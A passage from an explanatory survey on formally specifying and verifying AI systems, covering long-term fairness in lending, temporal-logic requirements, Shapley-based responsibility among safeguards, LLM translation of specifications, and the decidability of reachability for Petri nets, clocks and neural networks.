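| Year 3 | 40% and 40% | 582 | 763 | 181 |

An auditor who compares lending rates finds them exactly equal every year. But if a regulator forbids a gap of more than 150 points, the bank breaks that rule in the second year. The gap would grow even faster if people with lower scores became less likely to repay.

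The fairness rule does harm here because it leads the bank to make loans that hurt the average borrower in A. With these numbers, a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment profits only above four-fifths. A fairness rule can help applicants between those two levels, who would benefit from loans that the bank prefers to refuse, but it hurts borrowers if it pushes lending far below two-thirds.

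Liu and colleagues proved that equalising lending rates across groups can raise, lower or not change a group's average credit score. The same is true of *equal opportunity*, which equalises lending rates only among people who would repay. In their simulations with US credit scores from 2003, equal lending rates lowered Black borrowers' average score when a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, but equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, neither rule lowered it.

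Their analysis covered one round of lending. D'Amour and colleagues at Google extended it to many rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020). Srinivasan explains in *ML-fairness-gym* (2020) that a simulated bank that followed equal opportunity produced a wider gap in credit scores than a bank that only maximised profit, but also gave the disadvantaged group many more loans. Whether the group was better off depends on whether access to credit or creditworthiness matters more, so someone has to decide that before specifying which states are forbidden.

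The Google team also found that equal opportunity in each round doesn't guarantee equal opportunity overall. Suppose a bank approves 80% of creditworthy applicants from each group in one year and 40% in the next. Group A has 100 such applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, while group B has 300 and then 100. Over both years, the bank approves 200 of A's 400 creditworthy applicants (50%) and 280 of B's 400 (70%).

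### Long-term fairness research since 2025

In more recent simulations, people decide whether to apply for a loan. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) modelled 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with the men starting out wealthier on average. Wealth and past approvals both make a group more likely to apply. The lender was trained to balance profit against various measures of fairness.

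One version of the lender was penalised for differences in approval rates between creditworthy men and women. It soon reduced the difference to about 0.01, after which the penalty had little effect, but its records covered fewer and fewer women. By the end, men were applying four times as often as women, and the share of women who received a loan in each episode of the simulation had fallen to 1.8% from a peak of roughly 5 to 7%. The final wealth gap was 1,087 units, close to the 1,181 left by a lender optimised only for profit.

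Directly penalising the wealth gap reduced it to about 47 units, at the cost of a third of the maximum profit. Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term fairness requires measuring outcomes instead of decisions. Their results support a narrower claim, because two other lenders also used outcomes and ended with far larger gaps than the lender that ignored fairness. The one that maximised total wealth ended with a gap of 1,956, and the one that maximised the poorer group's wealth ended with a gap of 3,082. The model also leaves borrowers' wealth unchanged when they default, so the harm from excessive lending that Liu and colleagues described can't occur in it.

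Fairness and profit don't always conflict over time. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) identified conditions under which a fairer policy serves both the lender and the applicants better once the population has responded to it. The main condition is that accepting borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group makes them, on average, cheaper for the lender to serve in future than rejecting them would. In simulations with US credit data, giving fairness little or no weight was worse for at least one side and better for neither, provided the lender's costs came only from the loans it made.

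Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a lender's accuracy can improve because its loans have ruined people's credit. An applicant who defaults and drops to a very low score is easy to reject correctly next time. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) also finds that short-term and long-term fairness can be compatible, at least for one definition of short-term fairness.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, and *FairSense* (2025), itself a simulation method, cautions that the results are only as good as the model of the environment. Real records are harder to interpret. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports an audit of a public employment agency, where the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. The gap shrank even relative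 to the overall rate, a trend that an audit of either year alone would have missed. The data can't establish whether the agency became fairer or the mix of applicants and vacancies changed.

### Would a richer state be enough?

For safety properties, a step check would catch these failures if the state contained enough information about the past, so a sceptic could argue that they are no reason to check whole paths. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, every path that violates a safety property has a first point after which nothing can repair it. A checker with a complete record of the path and a correct statement of the property can identify the step that reaches that point. The difficulty is deciding what to record and obtaining it.

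A check can catch failures of order only if the state records the order of relevant events. SafetyDrift's state does this poorly because it keeps only the highest level of data exposure and tool power so far. Suppose an agent emails a colleague, then reads a sensitive file, and then permanently deletes a scratch file. Nothing has leaked, but the state now combines sensitive data, network use and an irreversible action, so the rules record a violation. The office agent's state avoids this mistake by recording whether the agent has sent an email since reading the file. To tell a redacted summary from a leak, it would also have to track which parts of the email came from the file, even after the agent had reworded them.

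To detect accumulated harm, the state needs a running total of everything that contributes to it. If ten agents each have their own disclosure limit, no single counter contains the total. The bank's annual check would need the average scores of both groups, because the lending rates don't show the widening gap. To check equal opportunity over several years, the bank would need to count all creditworthy applicants, including those it refused. It can only estimate that number, since it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.

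Feedback into data is harder still, because the state must represent people who are missing from the records and how they would respond to different decisions. Palit and colleagues considered adding each group's probability of applying to the state. A lender can't observe that probability directly, and if a group stops applying, the lender gets no more data about it. Two lending policies could then produce identical records but affect the group's wealth differently. Palit and colleagues argue that fixing this would require putting the policy into the state, and that the learning problem would then no longer be well defined. Someone verifying the system could still make this fix, since a model may contain facts that the lender can't observe. But the proof would then depend on assumptions about how people respond to refusals, and it might be impossible to test those assumptions with the lender's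 records.

A check can come too late even if it sees the complete state. After the first year, the gap between groups A and B is 127 points, below the limit of 150. If the bank has committed to lending to 40% of each group, it will break the limit the following year, so a useful check would have rejected the plan at the start. A bank that is free to pause lending would still be safe at 127 points, because a pause leaves both averages unchanged. To rely on a step check, the bank would have to prove that every state that passes has at least one permitted step to another state that passes, and then take only such steps. This is an inductive invariant for the bank's lending, and proving it requires reasoning about all the paths the bank could take.

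## Which meanings of responsibility can be written as formal properties?

A bank can prove that it will never breach a 150-point limit only after someone has written the limit down. Many requirements for AI systems start out far vaguer, and the word "responsible" has two meanings. In one sense, a benefits agency uses AI responsibly if its system never produces an unacceptable outcome. In the other, someone at the agency is responsible if they have to answer for such an outcome. Basir's definition deals only with outcomes, so an agency could satisfy it without naming anyone who would answer for a failure. Naming that person in advance also doesn't ensure that the system's outcomes will be acceptable.

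### Five forms of requirement

Requirements on outcomes take several logical forms, and the form determines what evidence can refute them.

| Form | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | A human can always override the system | AG override |
| Response | The agency eventually answers every appeal | AG (appeal → AF answer) |
| Deadline | The agency answers every appeal within 30 days | AG (appeal → AF≤30 answer) |
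| Probability bound | The chance of ever leaking a claimant's file is at most 0.1% | P≤0.001 (F leak) |
| Hyperproperty | Two applicants who differ only in a protected trait get the same decision | ∀π ∀π′ (alike(π, π′) → same decision) |

The arrow means "if … then", F means "eventually", and π and π′ stand for any two paths.

For the invariant, the state has to record whether a working override exists. The forbidden states are those without one, and a finite path to any of them refutes the requirement. But "can" also has a stricter reading, that an official who uses the override will stop the system. A run in which nobody tried the override can't show whether that is true. The formula AG EX stopped, in which E means "on some path" and X means "at the next step", is too weak to express this reading. It requires only that a stopped state be a possible next step from every reachable state,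 so a system that sometimes stops by itself and ignores the official would satisfy it. Strategic logics have an operator for what a person or group can bring about whatever everyone else does. With that operator, AG ⟨⟨official⟩⟩X stopped means that the official can always stop the system at the next step.

The response property is a liveness property, so no finite path can violate it. Forbidding every state with an open appeal would be too strict, because only leaving an appeal open forever violates the property. In a model with finitely many states, any violation contains a loop that the agency could repeat forever without answering. An analyst can search for such a loop by adding memory that stores an earlier state, then checking that no path returns to that state with the same appeal still open.

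The answer changes if paths are finite. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for checking the plans of language-model agents and treats each plan as a finite sequence. "Eventually" then means "before the plan ends", so a single finished plan with an unanswered appeal is a violation.

To express a deadline, a model must track time. Otherwise, an appeal that has waited two days and one that has waited two hundred produce the same state. If the state records the age of each open appeal in days, a 30-day deadline forbids every state with an age above 30, and one finite path can refute the requirement. Recording ages makes the model larger. With ages from 0 to 31, ten open appeals alone produce 32¹⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵.

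A probability bound permits leaks if they are rare enough, so it cannot be expressed as a set of forbidden states, and no single run can refute it. Five leaks in 1,000 independent runs would be strong evidence against a limit of 0.1%, but not a refutation, because a system that met the limit would still have a small chance, less than 0.4%, of leaking at least that often. Checking the bound requires a model with probabilities, or enough runs to estimate them.

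A *hyperproperty* is a requirement on several paths taken together. One example is the rule that an agency must treat a man and a woman alike if their applications match in every other respect. Approving the man and rejecting the woman breaks this rule, even though each decision could be acceptable on its own. No list of permitted paths can capture the rule. The list would have to include approving the man, because an agency that approves everyone follows the rule, and rejecting the woman, because an agency that rejects everyone also follows it. It would then permit an agency to do both.

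Two finite paths are enough to show that a system violates this rule. An analyst can also turn the rule into a reachability problem by running two copies of the model side by side on applications that differ only in the protected trait. The analyst then checks that no reachable joint state contains different decisions. If the model has 1,000 states, the combined model has up to a million. Indirect discrimination can still pass the check. For example, the agency would pass if it ignored sex but penalised part-time work, because the rule compares only applicants with the same working hours.

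A different requirement limits the gap in approval rates between groups. It can be checked on a single path, because one path contains many decisions. For two groups, the check needs only four counters, which track the applicants and approvals in each group. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops "fairness shields" that enforce such limits over a fixed number of decisions, or in repeating periods, by overruling a classifier with as little interference as possible. Suppose the rates may differ by at most ten points after 100 applicants from each group. If the agency has approved 45 of 100 in one group and 34 of 99 in the other, the shield has to approve the last applicant, regardless of the claim's merits.

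### Dividing responsibility among components

None of these formulas identifies those who must answer for a violation. One way to identify them is to measure how much each part of a system could have done to prevent the violation. *Responsibility and verification* (Mascle, Baier and colleagues, 2021) adapts the *Shapley value* for this purpose, a tool from cooperative game theory that divides the credit for a joint result among the members of a group.

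Suppose an office has three safeguards against its email agent leaking a confidential file. The mail program should hold every outgoing message, and a filter and a human reviewer can each cancel a message while it is on hold. The office prevents a leak only if the mail program holds the message and at least one of the other two cancels it.

The calculation begins with a game for every possible group of safeguards. A group scores 1 if it can keep the system out of the forbidden state whatever the other safeguards do, and 0 if it can't. Here the mail program and the filter together score 1, but the filter and the reviewer score 0, because a message that isn't held is sent before they can cancel it.

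For each possible order of adding the safeguards one at a time, the credit goes to the safeguard that raises the score from 0 to 1.

| Order of joining | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|
| mail program, filter, reviewer | filter |
| mail program, reviewer, filter | reviewer |
| filter, mail program, reviewer | mail program |
| filter, reviewer, mail program | mail program |
| reviewer, mail program, filter | mail program |
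| reviewer, filter, mail program | mail program |

The mail program gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. The filter and the reviewer get 1/6 each. For n safeguards, the general formula is

share(a) = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with a) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over all groups C that do not contain a, and v is a group's score. For the filter, the only nonzero term comes from the group containing just the mail program, and it equals 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6.

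An older measure, the *degree of responsibility*, depends only on the smallest group in which a component makes a difference. In this game, it is 1/2 for all three safeguards because each needs exactly one partner. Mascle and colleagues prefer the Shapley value because it is calculated from every group and so reflects the office's greater dependence on the mail program.

The shares still lose information. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) describes a railway junction where Alice can keep a train off a closed platform by herself, while Bob and Charlie can do so only together. Their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as in the mail example, even though the mail program can't guarantee safety alone. A regulator who saw only the figures could not tell whether one reliable component would be enough.

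### Looking forward and looking back

The shares above are *forward-looking* because they cover everything the system might do. After a leak, people usually want to know who was responsible for that run. Baier and colleagues' *backward-looking* version uses the same games but holds fixed the choices that safeguards outside the group made during the run.

Suppose the mail program held the message, but the filter let it through and the reviewer approved it. Either the filter or the reviewer could have prevented this leak alone, while the mail program had already acted to prevent it. The backward-looking shares are therefore 0 for the mail program and 1/2 each for the filter and the reviewer.

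If the mail program instead sends the message at once, the shares return to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The filter and the reviewer never saw the message, so it seems odd to hold them responsible for it. They receive a share because the run doesn't show how they would have behaved, and the calculation assumes the worst. The same assumption affects an example in which Rebeca fits ordinary glass instead of rock-proof glass and Ada breaks it with a rock. Julia, who threw nothing, gets the same 1/6 as Ada.

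An "optimistic" version assumes that safeguards would have behaved well wherever the run doesn't show what they would have done. It assigns all responsibility for the unheld message to the mail program. Baier and colleagues consider this version less interesting because it gives an equal share to everyone who has any responsibility. But in both cases it comes closer to ordinary judgement about whom to blame.

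The time needed to calculate responsibility depends mainly on the number of components. Solving one game takes time proportional to the size of the model, but n components form 2ⁿ groups, so three components require eight games and twenty require about a million. Even deciding whether a component has any responsibility is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Computing the exact share is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP-complete problem. Baier and colleagues' program can also estimate the shares by sampling groups. Mascle and colleagues note that even a single game can take doubly exponential time when the requirement is written in general temporal logic.

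A more serious difficulty is that the shares depend on how the analyst builds the model. Baier and colleagues add a scheduler that chooses which component moves next, and it can be assigned responsibility that belongs elsewhere. In a model of three generals exchanging messages, the scheduler's share was 100%, but it fell to 8% after the researchers separated each general's decision from sending it. Engineers can tolerate this when they use the shares to find faults. In one communication protocol, the researchers found a channel that could lose data because a sender with no choice to make had a surprising share. A court or disciplinary panel would need a much better reason to trust one model over another.

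### Could the agent have avoided it?

The test for each agent is simpler in strategic accounts. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) defines an agent as *passively responsible* for an outcome if it happened and the agent could have prevented it by acting differently while everyone else kept to their strategies. A strategy is a complete plan, including what someone would have done in situations that never arose.

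When the filter and the reviewer both pass a held message, this test finds each of them responsible. But suppose the mail program sends a message without holding it, and the filter and the reviewer would have passed it anyway. Correcting any one of these failures would not have prevented the leak, because the others would still have caused it, so the test finds nobody responsible. Shapley shares avoid this gap because they add up to 1 whenever the safeguards could have prevented the leak by working together.

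Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, deal with the gap by assigning what is left over to institutions. They measure a party's causal contribution as

κ = Pr(harm, given the run) − Pr(harm, given the run without that party's decisions)

A party's responsibility is proportional to κ if it should have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Institutions that could have set standards or monitored the system take the remainder, so the total is always 1. In the triple failure, every κ is zero and the institution bears all the responsibility, which seems reasonable for an office whose safeguards all failed. But the rule does not determine the size of the remainder in other cases. If two parties contributed 0.6 and 0.2, their shares could be 0.6 and 0.2, leaving 0.2 for the institution, or 0.75 and 0.25, leaving nothing.

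People also defend themselves by arguing that the alternative would have been worse. The reviewer could have prevented the leak by blocking all outgoing mail, but that would have stopped urgent messages too. Parker and colleagues therefore define a stricter notion, *liability*. An agent is liable only if some alternative would have prevented the outcome and, whatever the other agents did, would have served its values at least as well. Blocking all mail fails this test because it does worse when every message is harmless, while reading each message properly might pass.

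Assigning passive responsibility after the event requires knowing everyone's strategy, which Parker and colleagues acknowledge is a very strong demand, particularly for humans. They focus on using responsibility in advance, when an agent can consider every strategy the others might adopt. Cano Córdoba instead tests how well an agent's recorded behaviour fits the hypothesis that it intended the harm.

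### Blame by rules

Responsibility can also be defined by fixing in advance what each party must do and blaming whoever fails to do it. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) presents a logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions for contracts between two parties. In its example, two robots must lift a package together. A robot that fails to help gets a second chance, and it breaks the contract if it fails again. The logic records attempted actions as well as successful ones, because a record showing only that nobody lifted the package would not identify the robot that tried.

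The best-known scheme of this kind is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed for self-driving cars in 2017. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) explain in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* that a car which follows the rules may still be in a crash but will never be to blame for one. Part of the motivation for the scheme was the amount of driving that statistical evidence requires. To show by driving that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours, a company would need about a billion hours of data, equivalent to 1,000 people driving day and night for 114 years, and it would have to start again after every software update.

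The simplest rule sets a minimum gap between two cars in the same lane:

```
gap = v_rear·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_rear + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_front² / (2B)
```

The rear car may take ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and must then brake at b or harder. B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 79 metres.

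The argument that complying cars don't collide is an induction over time. The cars start with a safe gap. If the gap shrinks to the minimum, the rear car must respond within ρ seconds and brake until the gap is safe again. The formula allows for the worst behaviour of both cars, so they can't touch in the meantime, and the same reasoning applies from the new safe gap. The inductive invariant is that the gap is safe or the rear car is responding as required.

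Roohi and colleagues identify two conditions that need proof for the scheme as a whole. The rules must never blame a car that follows them, and they must blame at least one party in every crash. Without the second condition, rules that prevented nothing and blamed nobody would pass. Together, the two conditions imply that no crash occurs if everyone follows the rules.

The 2017 proofs were done by hand, some only in outline, and Roohi and colleagues found inconsistencies when they wrote the definitions precisely. They examined nine verification tools and concluded that none could even represent the five basic problems they posed.

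The guarantee also depends on the chosen numbers. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car needs a gap of about 90 metres. A driver who complied fully, keeping the required 79 metres, could still hit the front car. Choosing B therefore means deciding how much risk a careful driver may impose on others, which is partly an ethical judgement.

### From plain language to formulas

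Parker and colleagues do not address how people arrive at an agent's values or translate them into formulas. The translation is easy to get wrong. For example, someone might carelessly translate the rule "the agent must not send email after it reads the file" as AG (read → ¬send), which forbids only reading and sending at the same moment. The agent takes one action per step, so it can never violate this formula, and a verifier would approve the original, leaking version. The correct formula is AG (read → AG ¬send).

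Language models now do much of this translation. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for verifying agents, and report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language kept their meaning. The original study, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), tested whether models could turn descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks or painting floor tiles, into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The researchers converted each answer and the reference solution into graphs and checked whether they matched, so an answer could be worded differently and still count as correct.

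OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no special training for the task, produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time and a solvable problem 94.4% of the time, but the right problem only 24.8% of the time. Most of its problems were therefore solvable but wrong, and a planner would have solved them without any sign of the error. The best result overall was 34.2%, from a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that the researchers had trained on the task.

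These results probably understate how well the models understood the tasks. Zuo and colleagues found that many errors came from models adding object types that the supplied definitions did not use. When the researchers ignored those additions, accuracy rose greatly. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, found that half of the benchmark's 6,172 floor-tile descriptions contradict their reference solutions. These contradictions limited the best possible score on their sample of 300 tasks to 80.7%, which is too small a reduction to explain most of GPT-4o's errors.

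Newer models have scored much higher on an easier task. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals written by their company's employees, and all six scored between 92% and 96%. The models received the definitions and the list of objects, and had to translate only the goal.

Balyo and colleagues deliberately included 45 goals that the supplied definitions could not express. The correct answer was to say so, but each model invented a formal goal for between two and four of them. This error is especially worrying for anyone formalising values, because it produces a precise rule where none exists. The models made it much more often until the researchers added examples to the instructions showing why a goal might be impossible to express.

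Asking a model to check its own work isn't a dependable remedy. In Vaccarino and colleagues' experiments, self-review made 11.8% of the correct specifications incorrect. The researchers replaced self-review with fixed checks, such as comparing the number of objects in the description with the number in the translation, and kept a revision only if it reduced the faults those checks found. This lowered the figure to 1.3%. The checks cannot prove that a translation is right, because they don't compare it with any independent record of what the author meant.

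Temporal logic presents similar problems. Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time but capture the intended meaning less often. They found no study of open-ended tasks where the error rate in meaning was below 10%. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that people without training in logic can't easily tell whether a formula matches their requirement, so it asks models to explain which part of the formula corresponds to which part of the sentence. Even experts may disagree if the sentence is ambiguous. For strategic logics, *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses other language models to judge whether a translation preserves the original intent, and compares their verdicts with experts'.

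### Values without a measure

Better translation into formal properties won't help if people disagree about what they want to translate. Cano Córdoba observes that there is no consensus on what makes an AI system trustworthy, or on who has the authority to define it. Hu and colleagues point to harms that build up without crossing a detectable threshold at any step, such as the loss of autonomy as people delegate more of their choices. They propose continuous records that would let someone intervene early, but that person would still have to decide how much loss of autonomy is too much.

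Legitimacy is even harder to formalise. Roughly, a decision is legitimate if the body that made it had the right to do so and the people it affects have good reason to accept that authority. Some conditions for this are easy to write formally, such as requiring that an official with legal powers sign every decision and that the agency answer every appeal within 30 days. But an agency could meet both conditions while enforcing a law that its government imposed without consulting anyone.

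Adding more conditions leads to a regress. If the specification also requires that an authorised body set the thresholds, someone has to define "authorised", and people who reject the agency's authority may reject that definition too. No fact about the system's paths can settle this dispute over who may write the specification.

Numerical substitutes can also fail to capture what matters about a value. Under Basir's illustrative autonomy threshold of 0.80, an agency can pass when nobody had a real chance to review 200 of its 1,000 decisions, even if all 200 concern disabled claimants. Separate thresholds for each group would catch this, but only for groups listed in advance.

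Thresholds can still be useful. Laws often set exact limits where the underlying concept is vague. A voting age of 18 is public, applies equally to everyone and keeps officials from deciding whose judgement is good enough to vote, even though it doesn't measure political maturity. An autonomy threshold can be defended in the same way, as a decision that the public can examine and change. The danger is that an agency will treat the threshold as a measurement of legitimacy. It could then answer claimants who object that they have no real say by citing a score of 0.83.

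## Can a computer decide whether a forbidden state is reachable?

Once an agency has settled on its forbidden states, someone has to find out whether the system can reach one. This question is *decidable* for a given kind of model if one algorithm finishes and gives the right answer for every model of that kind, and *undecidable* if no such algorithm exists. A small change to the kind of model can make an easy question hard, or a hard one undecidable.

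### Searching finite systems

Models with finitely many states are the easiest to check. The search that found the email agent's leak visits each state once and follows each step once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the model.

Each added yes/no variable doubles the number of states, so n variables give 2ⁿ states. This problem is known as *state explosion*. One email agent with two variables has four states, but an office with 50 such agents has 100 variables and about 10³⁰ states. Listing them all at a billion states per second would take 40 trillion years.

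*Symbolic model checking* reduces this work by computing with formulas that describe whole sets of states. Suppose the office has repaired all 50 agents, so that none can send email after reading the file. The search starts from the single state in which nobody has read it. After one round, the set found so far is "at most one agent has read the file, and no email has gone out since". After two rounds it is "at most two agents", and after 50 rounds it includes every combination of agents. Round 51 adds nothing, so the search ends, having covered 2⁵⁰ states (about 10¹⁵) in 51 rounds.

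The formulas also have to stay short. Model checkers often store them as *binary decision diagrams*, flowcharts that test the variables in a fixed order and merge identical parts. To represent "at most 25 agents have read the file", the diagram needs only a running count, so about 1,300 tests are enough to describe more than half of the 10¹⁵ states. By 1990, researchers had used these diagrams to check models with more than 10²⁰ states.

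Some sets have no short description. For multiplication, the diagrams grow exponentially with the number of digits, whatever order the questions come in. In general, deciding reachability for a system with n yes/no variables is *PSPACE-complete*. The memory required grows polynomially with n, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Symbolic methods work well on systems with a regular structure, but they can't guarantee a quick answer.

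### Covering a marking and reaching it exactly

A search of a Petri net may never end. In the office that loses its reviewers, for example, every "defer" produces a new marking.

An algorithm can still answer questions about such nets, but how hard this is depends on the form of the question. A net *covers* a marking if it can reach some marking with at least as many tokens in every place. The requirement "There are never more than 500 open appeals" is about covering, because it is broken when one place holds 501 or more tokens.

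Covering is *EXPSPACE-complete*, which means that an algorithm can decide it using memory that grows exponentially with the size of the net, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable within such memory. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (2014) explains Richard Lipton's result that a net of size n² can simulate a counter that goes up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 10, a net of size 100 can therefore count to about 10³⁰⁸, and the shortest path to a forbidden marking can be that long.

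These worst cases are a poor guide to which algorithm to use. The algorithm used to prove the memory bound is useless in practice, according to *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, while an older, more practical one has a far worse worst case. *Occam's Razor Applied to the Petri Net Coverability Problem* (2016) reports good experimental results from a program that derives invariants of the net and combines them with a backward search from the forbidden markings.

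Deciding whether one exact marking is reachable is much harder than deciding covering. Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that the problem is decidable, and many researchers expected it to be EXPSPACE-complete, like covering. *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Elementary* (Czerwiński, Lasota and colleagues, 2018) refuted that expectation. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (Czerwiński and Orlikowski, 2021) and *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Primitive Recursive* (Leroux, 2021) independently raised the lower bound to match the best known algorithm, whose running time grows like the *Ackermann function*.

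Lasota (2022), in *Improved Ackermannian lower bound for the Petri nets reachability problem*, builds this function from a series of simpler ones. The first, A₁, doubles its input. Each later function takes n and applies the previous function n times, starting from 1.

| n | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

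A tower of four twos is 2^(2^(2^2)), or 65,536. The Ackermann function takes its values from the diagonal of the table, so its first four values are 2, 4, 16 and a tower of 65,536 twos. Deciding reachability can be extremely hard even for small nets. Leroux proved that with ten counters, no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time required.

Basir values Petri nets partly for being analysable, but for exact reachability this has little practical value unless the net has some helpful structure.

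### Forbidding a shortage

The harder question matters because many of Basir's forbidden conditions involve a shortage, such as too little emergency capacity or too few reviewers. "Capacity is at most e" is not a covering question, because adding tokens can end a shortage. Hiring a reviewer, for example, can make a forbidden marking of the office acceptable, whereas a marking that violates a covering requirement stays forbidden however many tokens are added.

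If the capacity has an upper limit, there is a simple remedy. The office has three reviewer posts, so an analyst can add a *complementary place* V for vacancies. It starts empty, and "cut" adds a token to it. If the office can also hire, hiring removes one. Then O + V is always 3, and

O ≤ e exactly when V ≥ 3 − e

The forbidden condition "R is at least 1 and O is 0" becomes "R is at least 1 and V is at least 3", so whether it can be reached is a covering question. The new place only keeps a record, so it doesn't change what the office can do. Lipton used the same technique in 1976, pairing each counter with a second one so that their sum stayed constant.

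No fixed total works for a place with no upper limit, such as a queue of appeals. To check whether the queue can ever be empty while some other condition holds, the analyst therefore has to solve the exact reachability problem.

### Safeguards that test for zero

Two inhibitor arcs are enough to make reachability undecidable. These safeguards let a transition fire only when a certain place is empty. For instance, an agency might use one to let a caseworker transfer to another team only when there are no appeals in the queue.

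Leroux's paper describes Petri nets as programs that add to and subtract from counters. This makes it easier to see that the difficulty of deciding reachability depends on when the program may test whether a counter is zero.

| Zero tests | Equivalent question about nets | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | Covering a marking | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Only at the end | Reaching a marking exactly | Ackermann-complete |
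| At any time, on two counters | Reachability with two inhibitor arcs | Undecidable |

A program with two counters and unrestricted zero tests is a *two-counter machine*. It needs only three kinds of instruction besides "stop": add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter, and jump to another line if a counter is zero. Marvin Minsky proved that such machines can carry out any computation. They can store several numbers in one counter by using them as exponents of different primes, so 3, 1 and 2 become 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600.

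A Petri net can represent such a machine with one place for each counter and one for each line of the program. A token marks the current line. Addition and subtraction need only ordinary arcs, but a jump on zero needs an inhibitor arc to prevent the net from jumping while the counter still holds tokens. Lines that test the same counter can share an inhibitor arc, so two are enough, one for each counter.

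An algorithm that decided reachability for these nets could then determine whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this, because a program could apply the algorithm to its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicted. Even for a single program, the question can be very hard. For example, a short program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it found one. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that it would never stop.

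Reachability remains decidable with some combinations of zero tests. *Reachability and Related Problems in Vector Addition Systems with Nested Zero Tests* (Guttenberg, Czerwiński and Lasota, 2025) studies nets whose counters have a fixed order, where testing one counter for zero also tests all those before it. Suppose an agency can close its monthly accounts only if no appeals are open, and its yearly accounts only if no appeals and no audits are open. These tests are nested, so reachability is decidable and no harder than for ordinary nets (Ackermann-complete). A single inhibitor arc is also a nested test.

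If a place has an upper limit, a complementary place removes the need for an inhibitor arc. Instead of testing that there are no reviewers, a transition can test that there are three vacancies by taking three tokens from V and returning them. Inhibitor arcs on staff posts therefore don't make reachability undecidable, but those on two unlimited backlogs might.

### Clocks and stopwatches

Reachability is also decidable for only some classes of hybrid automata, the standard models of hybrid systems such as the thermostat. It has long been known to be undecidable for *linear hybrid automata*, in which each variable changes at a constant rate that depends on the current mode.

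Reachability is decidable for *timed automata*, in which every variable is a clock. All the clocks run at the same speed, and the automaton can only reset them or compare them with whole numbers. A clock that measures the age of an appeal with a 30-day deadline has infinitely many possible values, but the automaton treats 12.3 and 12.7 days alike. The values fall into 62 groups: the whole numbers from 0 to 30, the 30 gaps between them, and everything above 30. With several clocks, the analyst also has to record which will reach its next whole number first, but the number of groups remains finite, so a search can cover them all. The search may still take a long time. John Fearnley and Marcin Jurdziński proved in 2015 that the problem is PSPACE-complete even with two clocks (cited in *Reachability in VASS Extended with Integer Counters*, 2026).

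Adding one stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes the problem undecidable in general. An agency might want a stopwatch to exclude days spent waiting for a claimant's documents. The finite grouping fails because pausing the stopwatch changes the difference between it and an ordinary clock, and the exact difference can store a number.

### One pass through a neural network

Many neural networks use *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. Each takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero:

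ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Every unit is either off, with output zero, or on, with output equal to its input. If an analyst fixes which units are on, the network becomes a linear function, and a standard method can quickly check whether that function can produce a forbidden output. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) on/off patterns.

Deciding whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output is NP-complete when linear constraints describe the inputs and outputs. A computer can quickly check a given pattern, but finding the right one may be hard.

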